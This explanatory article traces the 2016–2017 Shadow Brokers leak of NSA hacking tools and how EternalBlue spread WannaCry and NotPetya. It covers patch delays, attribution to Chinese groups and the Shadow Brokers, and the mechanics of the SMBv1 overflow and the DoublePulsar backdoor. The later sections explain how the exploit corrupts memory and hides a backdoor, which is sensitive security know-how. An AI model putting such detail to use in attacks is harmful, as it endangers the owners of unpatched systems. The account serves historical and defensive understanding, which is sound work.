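# The Shadow Brokers leak of NSA exploits and the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks

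## What exploits, patches and worms are

In 2016 and 2017 an unidentified group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spy agency. One of them, EternalBlue, broke into Windows computers through their file-sharing software. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it used on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. On 12 May the makers of WannaCry, a program that locked files and demanded payment, used EternalBlue to spread it around the world. On 27 June EternalBlue helped spread NotPetya, which destroyed data. Both attacks did great damage, although the fix had been available for 59 days before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya. This raises the questions of why the fix did not prevent the attacks and whether patching, luck, or efforts to keep the tools out of other hands limited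 the damage. The answers also bear on what might happen if thieves copied other dangerous software, such as an advanced AI model.

### The terms, on one file server

A hospital in early 2017 might have a server running Windows Server 2008 that holds shared folders of staff rotas, letters to patients and scans. PCs on the wards open those folders by sending the server messages in an agreed format, a protocol called Server Message Block (SMB). The server still accepts messages in the first version of the protocol, SMBv1.

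The Windows code that reads SMBv1 messages contains a mistake. Nobody notices, because ordinary PCs send ordinary messages. But according to Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017), the notice for the March update, an attacker who sends specially crafted messages to an SMBv1 server could run code of their own on it. A mistake of this kind is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. (NIST, the US standards institute, uses the word more widely and counts weak security procedures too. The 2017 flaw lay in the code.)

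An exploit is a program or technique that uses a vulnerability. Against the hospital's server, it would be a program that builds the crafted messages and sends them in the right order. Writing an exploit can take great skill, because crashing a server is easier than controlling it, but running one that somebody else has written can take very little. An exploit is a file, so a thief can copy it without removing the original, and the owner may not notice.

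As long as Microsoft does not know about the flaw, it is a zero-day, and there is no patch for the hospital to install. The SMBv1 flaw had stopped being a zero-day by 14 March 2017 at the latest. It then became what security researchers call an n-day, which Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains as a flaw that the maker has fixed but that stays open wherever the update is missing.

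Microsoft's update is a patch, which corrects the faulty code and so removes the vulnerability, but only on machines that install it. If the hospital owns 1,000 Windows machines and patches 950, the exploit still works on the other 50. Even a patched server is not completely safe, because an infected ward PC with permission to change the shared folders can still scramble the files in them.

An intruder who has broken into the server may install a backdoor so they can return without repeating the break-in. *Explore Terms*, a glossary from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines a backdoor as any method of getting around normal security measures to gain high-level access. EternalBlue installed one called DoublePulsar in the machine's memory. A later patch closes the flaw but isn't designed to find anything an intruder has already installed.

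A worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without a user's help, so an attacker doesn't have to pick each target. Once on the server, it searches the network for other machines that accept SMBv1 messages and sends them the exploit. Each machine it infects then does the same. Few vulnerabilities allow this. The attacker must be able to reach the flaw over a network and exploit it without anyone at the other end logging in, opening an attachment or clicking on anything. The SMBv1 flaw met these conditions.

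A made-up example shows why worms are so much worse than break-ins by hand, and how patching slows them. Suppose each infected machine tries to infect two others an hour and nobody has patched. The number of infected machines triples every hour, so one becomes 6,561 in eight hours. If nine in ten machines have the patch, each infected machine infects only 0.2 others an hour on average, and after eight hours about four machines are infected. The unpatched machines are still just as vulnerable to the exploit, but the worm takes far longer to reach them, and someone may unplug the network cable first. A patch therefore also helps protect machines that lack it, if enough of their neighbours have it and the attacker is relying on a worm.

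The way a program gets into the server doesn't determine what it does there. Ransomware encrypts the shared folders, making them unreadable without a key, and its operators demand money for the key. A wiper destroys the data, and its operators have no way to restore it. The hospital may be unable to tell at first which of the two it has, because a wiper can also display a ransom demand, as NotPetya did.

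### Why organisations patch late

On 14 March 2017 the hospital's administrator received MS17-010 among roughly two months' worth of updates, because Microsoft had delayed its February release. Trend Micro's *Exploits & Vulnerabilities*, a security company's commentary on the release, put a different SMB fix, MS17-012, first among the critical updates and listed MS17-010 after it as a second update for the same component. Two days after the release, CISA's *Microsoft SMBv1 Vulnerability* (2017), a short notice from the US government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, encouraged administrators to install MS17-010 but did not mention any attacks under way.

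Installing the patch usually means restarting the server, and the wards have no shared folders while it restarts. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), the US government's handbook on the subject, lists ordinary reasons for delay. The organisation may have to wait for a scheduled outage window, test the patch, update other software that works with the patched program, or train staff on what has changed. The handbook also describes a long-running disagreement within organisations between business managers, who see patching as planned downtime plus a risk of unplanned downtime, and security managers, who see it as maintenance, like servicing the company's vans.

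The fear of unplanned downtime has some basis. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (Nurse, 2025) reviews the research on why organisations leave known flaws open. Its clearest example of a bad update is the one that the security company CrowdStrike sent out in 2024, which crashed computers at hospitals, airlines and banks and cost an estimated $5.4 billion in the United States alone. In one survey that Nurse cites, over half of the professionals thought a badly executed patch was a greater risk to stability than a data breach. He also cites work suggesting that attackers never use most registered vulnerabilities, so waiting to patch a randomly chosen flaw may well be the better choice. But waiting is very risky when a worm can use the flaw, and the administrator has to identify such flaws from a long list on the day of release. In another survey that Nurse cites, 72 percent of respondents had left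 patches uninstalled because they found it hard to decide what to patch first.

Other causes have less to do with judgement. Small organisations may have nobody with the time or skill to do the work, and large ones often don't know what machines they own. Some machines cannot take a patch at all. If the computer that runs a hospital's scanner uses a version of Windows that Microsoft no longer supports, Microsoft will not normally release a patch for it. If the scanner's manufacturer has to approve changes, the hospital must wait for that approval. According to Nurse, NHS Digital, then the technology arm of England's health service, put the time to patch a medical device at up to three months from the patch's release in its guidance. For the patch released on 14 March 2017, that period ended on 14 June, 13 days before NotPetya but a month after WannaCry, so a hospital could have kept to the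 timetable and still lost its scanners on 12 May.

Britain's National Audit Office nevertheless concluded that health service organisations could have prevented or at least reduced WannaCry's effects with basic security practice, such as installing the patches they had been told to install. Nurse could not find out why they had not done so. He suspects that worry about keeping critical systems running played a part, which is plausible but unconfirmed. Slow patching is also normal outside hospitals. *CyberBinGym* (2026), a paper on AI agents and software updates, cites three earlier studies for the claim that even critical systems stay unpatched for months to years after a fix. Nurse reports that Australia's cyber security agency recommends patching internet-facing services within two weeks, or within 48 hours if an exploit exists. By that later standard, owners of exposed machines had until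 28 March 2017 at the latest to patch them, 17 days before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue.

### How a patch shows attackers the flaw

Delay in installing a patch is more dangerous because the patch itself exposes the flaw it fixes. *Patch2Vuln* (2026), a study of Linux updates, explains that a patch reveals both that a vulnerability existed and which code the maker changed to remove it.

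An attacker interested in the hospital's server would start by downloading the March update, as anyone could. They would then use a comparison program to list the functions that differ between the old and new versions of the file that handles SMBv1. Microsoft does not publish the source code of Windows, so they would have to read these functions as machine code, which is slow. If the new version checks the length of some field before copying it and the old version doesn't, the attacker would build a message in which that field is too long, send it to an unpatched test machine, and watch whether the machine crashes. A crash confirms that they have found the flaw. They would still have to turn the crash into control of the machine, which is often harder.

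For most of the history of patching, building an exploit from a patch took long enough to give defenders some time. *CyberBinGym* puts it at days or weeks of analysis by someone with substantial expertise. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or longer to come under attack, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits*. Language models have since cut the job to hours in some tests. The time available also depends on how attractive the flaw is. In June 2026, Microsoft patched a flaw in the core of Windows that a worm could use, and rated exploitation "less likely". But Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative told Help Net Security, in *Record Microsoft Patch Tuesday, fresh zero-day* (2026), that every researcher on the planet was taking the patch apart to build an exploit.

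In 2017 attackers had to do this work for only the first 31 days. From 14 April they could download a finished exploit, written by professionals and tested in use. The hospital's only remaining protection was any patches its administrator had installed by then.

### Tailored Access Operations and the Equation Group

Those professionals belonged to the NSA's Tailored Access Operations (TAO), its unit for breaking into foreign computer networks. Matishak (2026) writes in *NSA revives 'Tailored Access Operations' name for elite hacking unit* that TAO builds tools for specific foreign targets and uses them for espionage. It also helped create Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. Matishak (2026) reports in *NSA to host a hacker reunion in bid to rebuild secretive unit* that TAO's operators often leave behind spy software that collects data for months or years. Its staff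 grew from several hundred to more than 2,000. Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026) dates TAO's founding to 1997, while Matishak traces it to the early 1990s. The NSA dropped the name in a reorganisation that began in 2016, the year the Shadow Brokers appeared, and restored it in the summer of 2026.

People outside the agency attributed the unit's work to the "Equation Group". Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, gave that name in February 2015 to whoever was behind a set of unusually advanced spying tools, because of their heavy use of encryption. Kaspersky had found about 500 infections in at least 42 countries and thought the true number could be in the tens of thousands, because the software removed itself. The company did not name the NSA. The evidence for the link is circumstantial but consistent. Researchers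 found NSA codewords inside the software, the timestamps fit office hours on the US east coast, and two former NSA employees told Reuters that Kaspersky's analysis was right. In August 2016 the Shadow Brokers announced that they had the Equation Group's files.

An intelligence agency keeps exploits so that it can break into its targets' computers. Suppose TAO wants to read the files of a foreign ministry that runs the same Windows software as the hospital. With an exploit for the SMBv1 flaw, TAO can enter the ministry's server and install spy software. If the NSA reports the flaw, Microsoft will write a patch for all its customers, including the ministry, and the exploit will eventually stop working there. The exploit is therefore most useful while Microsoft doesn't know about the flaw. But during that time the hospital is also vulnerable to anyone else who discovers the flaw or steals the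 exploit from the NSA. The US government weighs these interests for each flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

### Containment and adaptation

Once an agency decides to keep such a tool, containment and adaptation can limit the harm it might do in the wrong hands. Containment means keeping the tool from others or recovering it. For the NSA's exploits, this included guarding the networks that held them, checking the people with access, and finding a thief before he passed the files on. Adaptation means reducing the harm the tool can do once others have it.

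Patching is the plainest form of adaptation. Souppaya and Scarfone point out that only patching and upgrading remove the flaw while leaving the software's functions intact. They also list several other forms. A hospital that cannot yet patch its server can put it behind a firewall that blocks SMB messages from outside, or move it to a separate part of the network. It can switch off SMBv1 if nothing in the building depends on it. It can buy insurance, which spreads the cost of an attack but doesn't prevent one. Good backups are also a form of adaptation, because they let a hospital restore its folders after ransomware or a wiper, though they don't keep a worm out.

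Containment and adaptation fall to different people. A single agency, with police support, can attempt containment, but one lapse may undo it. After 14 April 2017 anyone could have a copy of EternalBlue, and arrests would not have removed those copies. Adaptation depends on a vendor to release a patch and on a very large number of owners to install it, each with a limited budget and reasons to delay. It can succeed in part, because every patched machine is one fewer that the exploit works on. It can also begin before containment has visibly failed. Microsoft released its patch a month before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, so administrators who had installed it by 14 April had already protected their machines against EternalBlue.

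## How the NSA's tools were stolen and published, 2016 to April 2017

The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue 244 days after the group first appeared. During those eight months they released other NSA material in batches, the FBI looked for the source of the leak, and the NSA warned Microsoft. By then, at least two other hacking groups had NSA tools and had told nobody about them.

### The releases, from the auction to EternalBlue

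On 13 August 2016 an unknown Twitter account linked to an invitation to bid on "Equation Group" cyber weapons. The Shadow Brokers offered two encrypted archives. They gave away the password to one as a sample and promised the other, which they said held the best files, to the highest bidder. Losing bidders would get no refund. The group also said it would release more data to everyone if it received a million bitcoin, which was about $576 million and roughly a fifteenth of all the bitcoin in circulation. *Equation*, the security company Symantec's Q&A about the leak, reported that the group had received 63 payments worth about $1,023 after ten days. Fortune (2016) reported that most people thought the auction was a ploy to attract attention, which is more plausible than the group expecting to raise half a billion dollars.

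The sample contained about 4,000 files, mostly scripts and exploits for firewalls and routers, the devices that control what traffic enters an organisation's network. Cisco, a large maker of these devices, found exploits for two flaws in its firewalls. It had fixed one in 2011 but did not know about the other. The newest file in the archive dated from October 2013, so the NSA had probably been able to attack Cisco's customers through the unknown flaw for almost three years, as had anyone who stole the exploit in that time. Outsiders then altered one of the Cisco exploits, ExtraBacon, to work on newer versions of Cisco's software, according to De Tomas Colatin's *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)*, an entry in a toolkit on international cyber law.

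Anyone could have claimed that their own hacking tools came from the NSA, so researchers looked for evidence of who had made them. Kaspersky, which had named the Equation Group the year before, compared the files with its older samples in Securelist's *Rare implementation of RC5/RC6 in ‘ShadowBrokers’ dump connects them to Equation malware*. Both used RC5 and RC6, encryption methods whose set-up repeatedly adds a fixed number. Most public versions of the code add the hexadecimal number 9E3779B9. The Equation Group's code subtracted 61C88647 instead, which gives the same result because the two numbers add up to 2^32, where 32-bit arithmetic starts again from zero. More than 300 of the leaked files did the same, and Kaspersky thought it highly unlikely that someone had faked them all. But Symantec then found these values in many other files. It suggested that the compiler, the program that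 turns source code into machine code, had made the change automatically, which would make the match weak evidence of who wrote the tools.

Some of the tools also had names that appeared in the NSA files Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave to journalists in 2013. Those names were already public, so a forger could have copied them. Better evidence came on 19 August from a previously unpublished Snowden document, a manual that told NSA staff to track one piece of malware with the string "ace02468bdf13579". Biddle (2016), in *The NSA Leak Is Real, Snowden Documents Confirm*, reported for The Intercept that the leaked files contained authentic NSA software. Nextgov's *Yup! NSA Got Hacked* (2016) explained that the same string appears in SECONDDATE, a leaked tool for intercepting internet traffic. A forger without access to the manual could hardly have guessed it. The NSA declined to say whether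 anyone had breached its security, according to The Express Tribune's *Snowden documents show NSA leak is real* (2016).

On 31 October the group published a list of servers that the Equation Group had supposedly broken into, along with the names of seven more tools. The list embarrassed the NSA and helped the servers' owners, but it contained no code that attackers could run. On 8 January 2017 the group published a listing of files it held. According to *The Story of Jian*, a study for the security company Check Point (Itkin and Cohen, 2021), this listing clearly showed that the group had the "Eternal" exploits and DanderSpritz, the NSA's program for controlling a computer after a break-in. A few days later the Shadow Brokers announced that they were leaving and released a batch of Windows files.

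The Shadow Brokers returned on 8 April with a post that complained about, among other things, President Trump's missile strike on a Syrian airfield. The post included the password to the archive they had tried to auction, so anyone who had kept the encrypted file since August could open it for free. The archive held more hacking tools, mainly for Unix-like systems rather than Windows.

The release of 14 April, which the group titled "Lost in Translation", contained the Windows tools. These included the related exploits EternalBlue, EternalRomance and EternalSynergy; the DoublePulsar backdoor; DanderSpritz; and FuzzBunch, a program for launching the exploits. The release also contained an NSA analyst's working files on breaking into SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. Few people doubted the group by this time, but new evidence also supported its claims. Microsoft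 said the same day that it had already patched most of the exploits, which meant that they used real flaws. Itkin and Cohen later matched two of the exploits in DanderSpritz, with some uncertainty, to flaws used by Equation Group exploits from years earlier. Kaspersky had found those older exploits on a disc that someone had tampered with before it was sent to people at a scientific conference in Houston.

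### Attempts at containment

In August 2016 the group posted its instructions on GitHub, a code-sharing site, which soon removed the page. This made the files slightly harder to find, but people had already downloaded them, and WikiLeaks said within days that it had its own copy, Fortune reported. Removing links could not stop the second archive from spreading either, because people could store and share it before they could read it. The group then needed to publish only one line of text to let everyone with a copy open it. Itkin and Cohen found that one exploit from the April release had been publicly available on GitHub for four years.

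In August 2016 EternalBlue was not yet public, so investigators might still have prevented the April 2017 release if they had found everyone who held the Windows tools. According to De Tomas Colatin, they considered whether an NSA employee had used the tools in an operation and left them exposed on a remote computer. The files could also have come from a staging server, a machine outside the agency that the NSA uses to launch attacks.

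The best-known suspect was Harold Martin, a former contractor who had supported TAO from 2012 to 2015. His arrest became public in October 2016. The Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a reprint of the Washington Post's report of 16 May 2017, says he had allegedly taken virtually the agency's entire library of hacking tools. Former officials told the Post that the Shadow Brokers' tools were identical to the ones he had allegedly taken. When the agency discovered the breach in the summer of 2016, its director, Michael Rogers, told President Obama that he considered himself accountable.

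The releases continued after Martin's arrest. While he was in custody, the group posted messages signed with its secret cryptographic key, so he cannot have been the only person behind the Shadow Brokers, although they could have obtained their files from him. In 2019 he pleaded guilty to retaining national defence information and received nine years in prison. The charge did not require prosecutors to show that he had passed the files to anybody.

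Nghia Pho, a TAO developer, also took classified material home between 2010 and 2015. He pleaded guilty in December 2017 and was sentenced to five and a half years in prison in September 2018. Prosecutors did not accuse him of supplying the Shadow Brokers either. The two prosecutions may have deterred other employees from taking work home, and they let the government seize the copies both men had kept. But EternalBlue had already been public for more than a year when the men were sentenced.

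### The warning to Microsoft

The NSA also helped defenders adapt by telling Microsoft about the flaw. Almost everything known about this comes from the Post's report in the Daily Herald. The report's sources were mostly former employees and officials speaking anonymously, and the NSA did not respond to requests for comment.

According to the former employees, the agency used EternalBlue for more than five years. At first it often crashed the computers it attacked, so the hackers nicknamed it "EternalBlueScreen", after the blue screen Windows shows when it crashes. A crash might alert the target, and a senior supervisor had to approve each use. The agency later made the exploit more stable. One former employee called the intelligence it brought in "unreal". Some officials discussed whether the flaw it exploited was dangerous enough to report to Microsoft, but the agency kept the flaw secret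 until it learned of the theft.

The report does not say when the warning came. A former senior administration official said that after the first release, in August 2016, the exploits had lost some of their intelligence value and the administration decided to have the NSA alert the affected vendors. It isn't clear whether these included Microsoft, since the August sample mostly concerned firewalls. If Martin had the whole library, the NSA had reason to worry about EternalBlue from that summer on. But it may not have known that the Shadow Brokers had the exploit until they published their list of files on 8 January 2017.

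The public dates fit a warning around January. Microsoft cancelled its regular release of patches on 14 February and patched the flaw on 14 March, 65 days after the list appeared. Many people have inferred that Microsoft held back the February release to finish the fix for EternalBlue. This is plausible, but the Post's report does not mention the cancellation, and Itkin and Cohen give no reason for it in their timeline. If the fix was ready in February, the cancellation left administrators four fewer weeks to install it before WannaCry, but it made no difference to them if Microsoft cancelled the release because the fix was unfinished.

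Microsoft confirmed on 14 April that the March patch covered EternalBlue but did not say who had reported the flaw. Some observers guessed that the NSA had, and a month later the Post's sources supported that guess. In the Daily Herald reprint, the only person who said so under his own name was Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official then at a think tank, and the report does not explain how he knew. He complained that no senior official had told the public how serious the flaw was. The lack of a warning may help explain why Trend Micro ranked another fix above MS17-010. Administrators were choosing among dozens of updates without knowing that the NSA had used one of the flaws for years and that thieves had the exploit. A public warning would have helped them choose, but it would also have shown attackers which patch to study.

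### The groups that already had the tools

Microsoft was also late because hackers were already using variants of NSA tools, though few people knew this in 2017. In 2019 Symantec's *Buckeye* reported that a group the company calls Buckeye had been using them since at least 31 March 2016, more than four months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec's report does not name a country, but CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team of the EU institutions, describes Buckeye as Chinese. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak* adds that researchers have linked the group to China's Ministry of State Security.

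Buckeye first used the tools against a target in Hong Kong and, an hour later, against an educational institution in Belgium. Its exploit program, Bemstour, broke into Windows through its file-sharing software and installed a version of DoublePulsar. Bemstour relied on two flaws. One was the flaw behind EternalRomance, which Microsoft fixed in March 2017 with MS17-010, the same update that fixed EternalBlue's flaw. The other revealed the layout of the target's memory, information the exploit needed. Nobody outside the group seems to have known about the second flaw until Symantec reported it to Microsoft in September 2018. Microsoft patched it in March 2019.

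Symantec thinks Buckeye may have rebuilt the tools from recordings of an NSA attack. This can work because everything a network exploit needs to break in has to be sent to the target. Suppose TAO attacks the foreign ministry from the earlier example, and the ministry records all traffic to its server. The recording contains every crafted message in the right order, and the backdoor's code. If the ministry's analysts notice the attack, they can send the same messages to a test computer running the same version of Windows. The test computer may crash, because some values in the messages depended on the original server's memory. Working out which values to change takes skill, but it is much easier than discovering the flaw, and it doesn't require breaking into the NSA.

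The details of Buckeye's tools fit this explanation. Bemstour used the NSA's flaw to break in but found the memory layout in its own way, as one would expect if its makers had to fill in a missing part. Buckeye never used FuzzBunch, which NSA operators ran on their own side and did not need to send to a target. Its copy of DoublePulsar could also attack newer versions of Windows than the copy the Shadow Brokers later released could, so it probably came from a different theft. Symantec thinks it less likely that Buckeye got the tools from a poorly secured NSA server or an insider. In its press release, published by Scoop as *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers*, Symantec was more confident than in its technical report, calling Buckeye the first case it had seen of a group recovering unknown tools used against it and then attacking others with them.

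The evidence of copying is stronger in a case that Itkin and Cohen described in 2021. The US arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin had reported an exploit to Microsoft, which fixed the flaw in March 2017 and attributed the exploit to APT31, another Chinese group. The exploit, which Itkin and Cohen call Jian, gave an intruder already inside a Windows machine full control of it. They found that Jian closely matched EpMe, an NSA exploit from 2013 that was in the "Lost in Translation" release.

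Two teams can discover the same flaw independently, so the researchers looked for similarities that the flaw did not require. Both programs arranged their fake data in memory almost identically. Both opened a window called "h", and both gave a printer driver a name made of two East Asian characters that mean nothing together in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. The exploit worked equally well when the researchers changed these values, so two programmers working separately were very unlikely to choose the same ones.

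Mistakes in Jian indicate that APT31 copied it from the NSA's EpMe. Jian contains code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. This code made sense in the NSA's software because EpMe shared a module with another exploit that did work on Windows 2000. APT31 apparently copied the module without understanding what that part was for. Its programmers also left in a note calling the flaw an "overflow", which is a different kind of error. The NSA's exploits had used the window name "h" since at least 2008.

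The oldest part of Jian is dated October 2014, two and a half years before the Shadow Brokers published EpMe. Itkin and Cohen conclude that APT31 had the NSA's actual files, for both 32-bit and 64-bit Windows, which recorded traffic alone would not explain well. An exploit like EpMe runs on the victim's computer, so a victim who notices the intruder in time can keep the file. APT31 may have captured the files when the NSA attacked a Chinese target or some other network that APT31 was watching. It may also have broken into the machines from which the NSA launched its attacks.

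An agency can therefore lose a tool even if nobody steals from its network. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) points out that using a tool gives others the chance to reuse it. One of the former employees in the Daily Herald reprint had worried about this, saying that the entire Department of Defense would have been vulnerable if a target had discovered EternalBlue and turned it against the United States. But Buckeye and APT31 kept what they had found to themselves, and Symantec believes Buckeye most likely wanted to steal information. The Shadow Brokers made the tools available to everyone, including criminals who could never have rebuilt an exploit from recorded traffic.

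### Who the Shadow Brokers were

Who took the files and who published them are both unknown. They may have been different parties, because a foreign intelligence service could have published files that a careless employee had lost.

Russia is most often suspected of publishing the tools. The group appeared while Russian hackers were interfering in the 2016 US election and Washington was considering how to respond. Many people then read the first release as a warning to Obama not to retaliate for the theft of the Democratic National Committee's emails. Snowden and Dave Aitel, a former NSA computer scientist, also guessed Russia (Schneier, 2016, *Major NSA/Equation Group Leak*). The group's complaint about the strike on the Syrian airfield fits too, since Russian forces used that airfield. None of this is direct evidence, though, and a group that wanted to look Russian could have written the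 same complaint.

Schneier (2017), in *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?*, raised a better objection, which was that he couldn't see why Russia would publish the tools. He could think of only two plausible countries, Russia and China, and China was trying to get on with the United States at the time. But a government that had the NSA's tools could use them to attack other countries and to detect American hacking at home, as long as the NSA did not know it had them. Russia would have lost most of that advantage by publishing them. The warning theory answers this objection only if Russia thought that frightening the United States mattered more than keeping the tools, or believed that the NSA already knew about the theft. Schneier seems to have become more comfortable with the Russian theory later. *Chinese Hackers Stole an NSA Windows Exploit in 2014* (Schneier, 2021) describes the publishers as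 Russian hackers who were probably affiliated with the government. Aitel became less sure, and said in 2019 that "anything could be true".

Suspicion of an insider rests mainly on what the group had. The journalist James Bamford and the security researcher Matt Suiche both suggested early on that someone inside the NSA had stolen the tools. The Martin and Pho cases show that TAO's staff and contractors could walk out with large amounts of secret material. The dates also fit, since both men were taking files in 2013 and the newest files in the August sample date from October of that year. Snowden is an unlikely source because he had fled the United States months earlier. A forgotten staging server could explain the firewall tools, which an operator might need for a particular attack. It explains the April release less well, because an operator would have had little reason to leave a large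 collection of Windows tools and an analyst's working files about SWIFT there.

The group's messages reveal little about who they were or why they acted. Their English was so broken that it looked deliberate, and money does not explain well why they gave away an archive they had tried to sell. *Tajne narzędzia NSA trafiły do sieci. Potem przyszły globalne cyberataki*, a 2026 article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, reported that former NSA employees still suspected a current or former colleague, while the most widespread theory remained a Russian intelligence operation. Nearly ten years after the first release, the authorities had not arrested or charged anyone over the leak.

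## How EternalBlue works and how quickly others put it to use

Criminals were using the leaked tools within days of their publication on 14 April 2017. The flaw that EternalBlue targets gave an attacker complete control of a machine, and the NSA had already done the hardest part, developing a working exploit.

### The programming error

Grossman's study for Check Point, *EternalBlue* (2017), traces the main flaw to the way a server converts lists of extended attributes, small labels that Windows can attach to a file. Each label has a name and a value, such as "author" and "J. Smith". An SMBv1 message can carry a list of these labels in a format from OS/2, a 1980s operating system, and the server then converts the list into the newer Windows format.

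The list starts with its size in bytes. Before converting any records, the server checks whether they all fit within that size. If one runs over the end, the server ignores it and everything after it. The server calculates how much memory the records that fit will need, reserves a buffer of that length, and corrects the recorded size. It then converts the records in order until it has processed the recorded number of bytes.

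The server stores the size as a 32-bit number, but the code that corrects it mistakenly rewrites only the lower 16 bits, which can hold values up to 65,535. Similarly, someone who tried to change 1,000 to 950 by rewriting only the last three digits would end up with 1,950.

The error does no harm in lists smaller than 65,536 bytes, because the upper 16 bits are all zero. But suppose a list has a recorded size of 65,536 and the server should reduce it to 60,000. In binary, 65,536 is a one followed by sixteen zeros, so the one is in the upper half. The code writes 60,000 into the lower half and leaves the one in place, so the new size is 65,536 + 60,000 = 125,536. The server has reserved only enough memory to convert 60,000 bytes of records, but it now converts 125,536. The extra data runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites whatever comes next in memory.

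Liu (2021), in *Working mechanism of Eternalblue and its application in ransomworm*, found that during the exploit the recorded size of the attacker's list should shrink from 65,536 to 65,373 but grows to 130,909. The list has 607 records but the buffer has room for only 606, and the last record contains the data the attacker wants to write into the neighbouring memory.

The kind of SMB message that normally carries this list has only 16 bits for its length, so an attacker should not be able to send a list of 65,536 bytes or more. But Grossman found that the server does not check whether a long transfer ends with the same kind of message it began with, so an attacker can start with a kind that allows more data. This second bug makes the first one usable. It may also help explain why the first bug survived so long, since a tester who sent only proper messages would never have triggered it.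 EternalBlue also uses a third bug, which lets the attacker reserve a block of the server's memory of a chosen size.

Microsoft's *Analysis of the Shadow Brokers release and mitigation with Windows 10* (2017) describes the flaw as a buffer overrun, or buffer overflow, and Grossman agrees. The server writes too much data into memory that it has properly reserved. This differs from a "use-after-free", in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. The two are easy to confuse here because the attacker makes the server release a block of memory so that the converted list will probably land in the gap, but the server is allowed to reuse that gap.

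### From the error to control of the machine

Writing random data past the end of a buffer will probably crash the program. To take control, the attacker has to influence what comes after the buffer in memory. EternalBlue does this by opening many network connections to the server. The server sets aside a block of memory for each connection, and one of these blocks will probably end up directly after the buffer.

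Each block contains the address where Windows will store the next data that arrives over the connection, and another address that leads to the function Windows runs when the connection closes. The overflow changes both to point to a region of memory that, on Windows 7, has a fixed address and is allowed to run code. The attacker then sends a program over the connection. Windows stores it in that region and runs it when the connection closes.

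This depends partly on luck. The attack fails if the right block isn't behind the buffer, and Grossman notes that it usually takes more than one attempt. Such failures probably caused some of the crashes that led NSA hackers to call the exploit "EternalBlueScreen".

When the attack works, the attacker's program runs in the kernel, the part of the operating system that controls everything else on the machine. From there it can read any file, change any running program and interfere with antivirus software. The attacker doesn't need a second exploit to gain administrator privileges.

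The attacker doesn't need a password, and nobody at the other end has to click on anything. Versions of Windows before Windows 8 accepted anonymous connections to part of the file-sharing service by default, and an attacker could send all the messages EternalBlue needs over them. As *Ransomware* (2022) points out, the file-sharing service started automatically with Windows, with SMBv1 included, so a machine could be exposed even if its owner had never shared a file.

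Firewalls typically block SMB messages from the internet, as Microsoft noted, which protected many organisations from direct attack. But office PCs need SMB to reach shared folders, so firewalls usually let it through inside the building. An attacker who had infected one laptop on a hospital's network could often send the exploit to every other Windows machine there.

The flaw affected more versions of Windows than the exploit did. Tenable's *CVE-2017-0144* reproduces the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, which lists Windows Vista through Windows 10. The leaked EternalBlue worked on Windows 7 and earlier versions, but not on Windows 10. The security company mnemonic (2017) explained that the leaked material seemed to date from 2013 or earlier, before Microsoft released Windows 10 in 2015. By then Microsoft had stopped Windows from running code in the region of memory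 that EternalBlue used. The latest 64-bit versions of Windows 10 also moved that region to an unpredictable address.

Newer machines therefore had some protection even without the patch. This protection was weaker than the patch because a better exploit could still use the flaw. Researchers had built one by June, and RiskSense's *ETERNALBLUE Exploit Analysis and Port to Microsoft Windows 10* (2017) describes it.

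### DoublePulsar and EternalRomance

EternalBlue delivers a program called DoublePulsar, which does little damage itself but lets the attacker load other software. According to Trend Micro's *Malware Using Exploits from Shadow Brokers Leak Reportedly in the Wild*, an attacker can use it to insert code into running programs. A spy could load a program that records keystrokes, and a criminal could load ransomware.

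DoublePulsar is hard to notice because it hides inside the file-sharing service. Microsoft explained how this works in its analysis of the backdoor that EternalRomance installs. The service has a table that matches each SMB command to a function, and the exploit changes the entry for a reserved command that almost never appears in normal traffic. The attacker sends that command to reach the backdoor, while users can still open their shared folders.

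The DoublePulsar backdoor exists only in memory, so restarting the machine removes it. Restarting the hospital's server to install MS17-010 would therefore have removed DoublePulsar, but not any software an intruder had permanently installed through it.

DoublePulsar also had insecure cryptography, according to RiskSense, which thought the tool unsuitable even for professional security testing because its methods had become widely known. One attacker could therefore use a copy that another had installed. Recorded Future, a company that tracks online threats, cites research by Cisco's Talos team suggesting that WannaCry did this, checking each machine for DoublePulsar first and using EternalBlue only if it didn't find it.

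EternalRomance gives the attacker the same control through a different error, called type confusion, in which a program treats one kind of data as if it were another. This lets the attacker write data at a chosen distance from an object in the server's memory. EternalRomance first makes the server reveal some of its memory, including the locations of several SMB objects and whether Windows is the 32-bit or 64-bit version. It can then change one of these objects so that the attacker can read and write anywhere in the server's memory. EternalBlue doesn't obtain these locations and relies instead on addresses that its makers knew in advance. The original EternalRomance failed on Windows 8 and later because Windows no longer ran code from the memory where the exploit put its backdoor. EternalBlue failed there for a similar reason.

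### What MS17-010 fixed

MS17-010 fixed both flaws along with several others in SMBv1, and it covers six entries in the public catalogue, CVE-2017-0143 to CVE-2017-0148. Fixing EternalBlue's main error only required the code to write back all 32 bits of the size instead of 16. The update did not remove SMBv1 or switch it off, and Microsoft continued to advise customers to disable it if they could. The catalogue does not list Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported, as an affected version, although RiskSense includes XP among EternalBlue's original targets.

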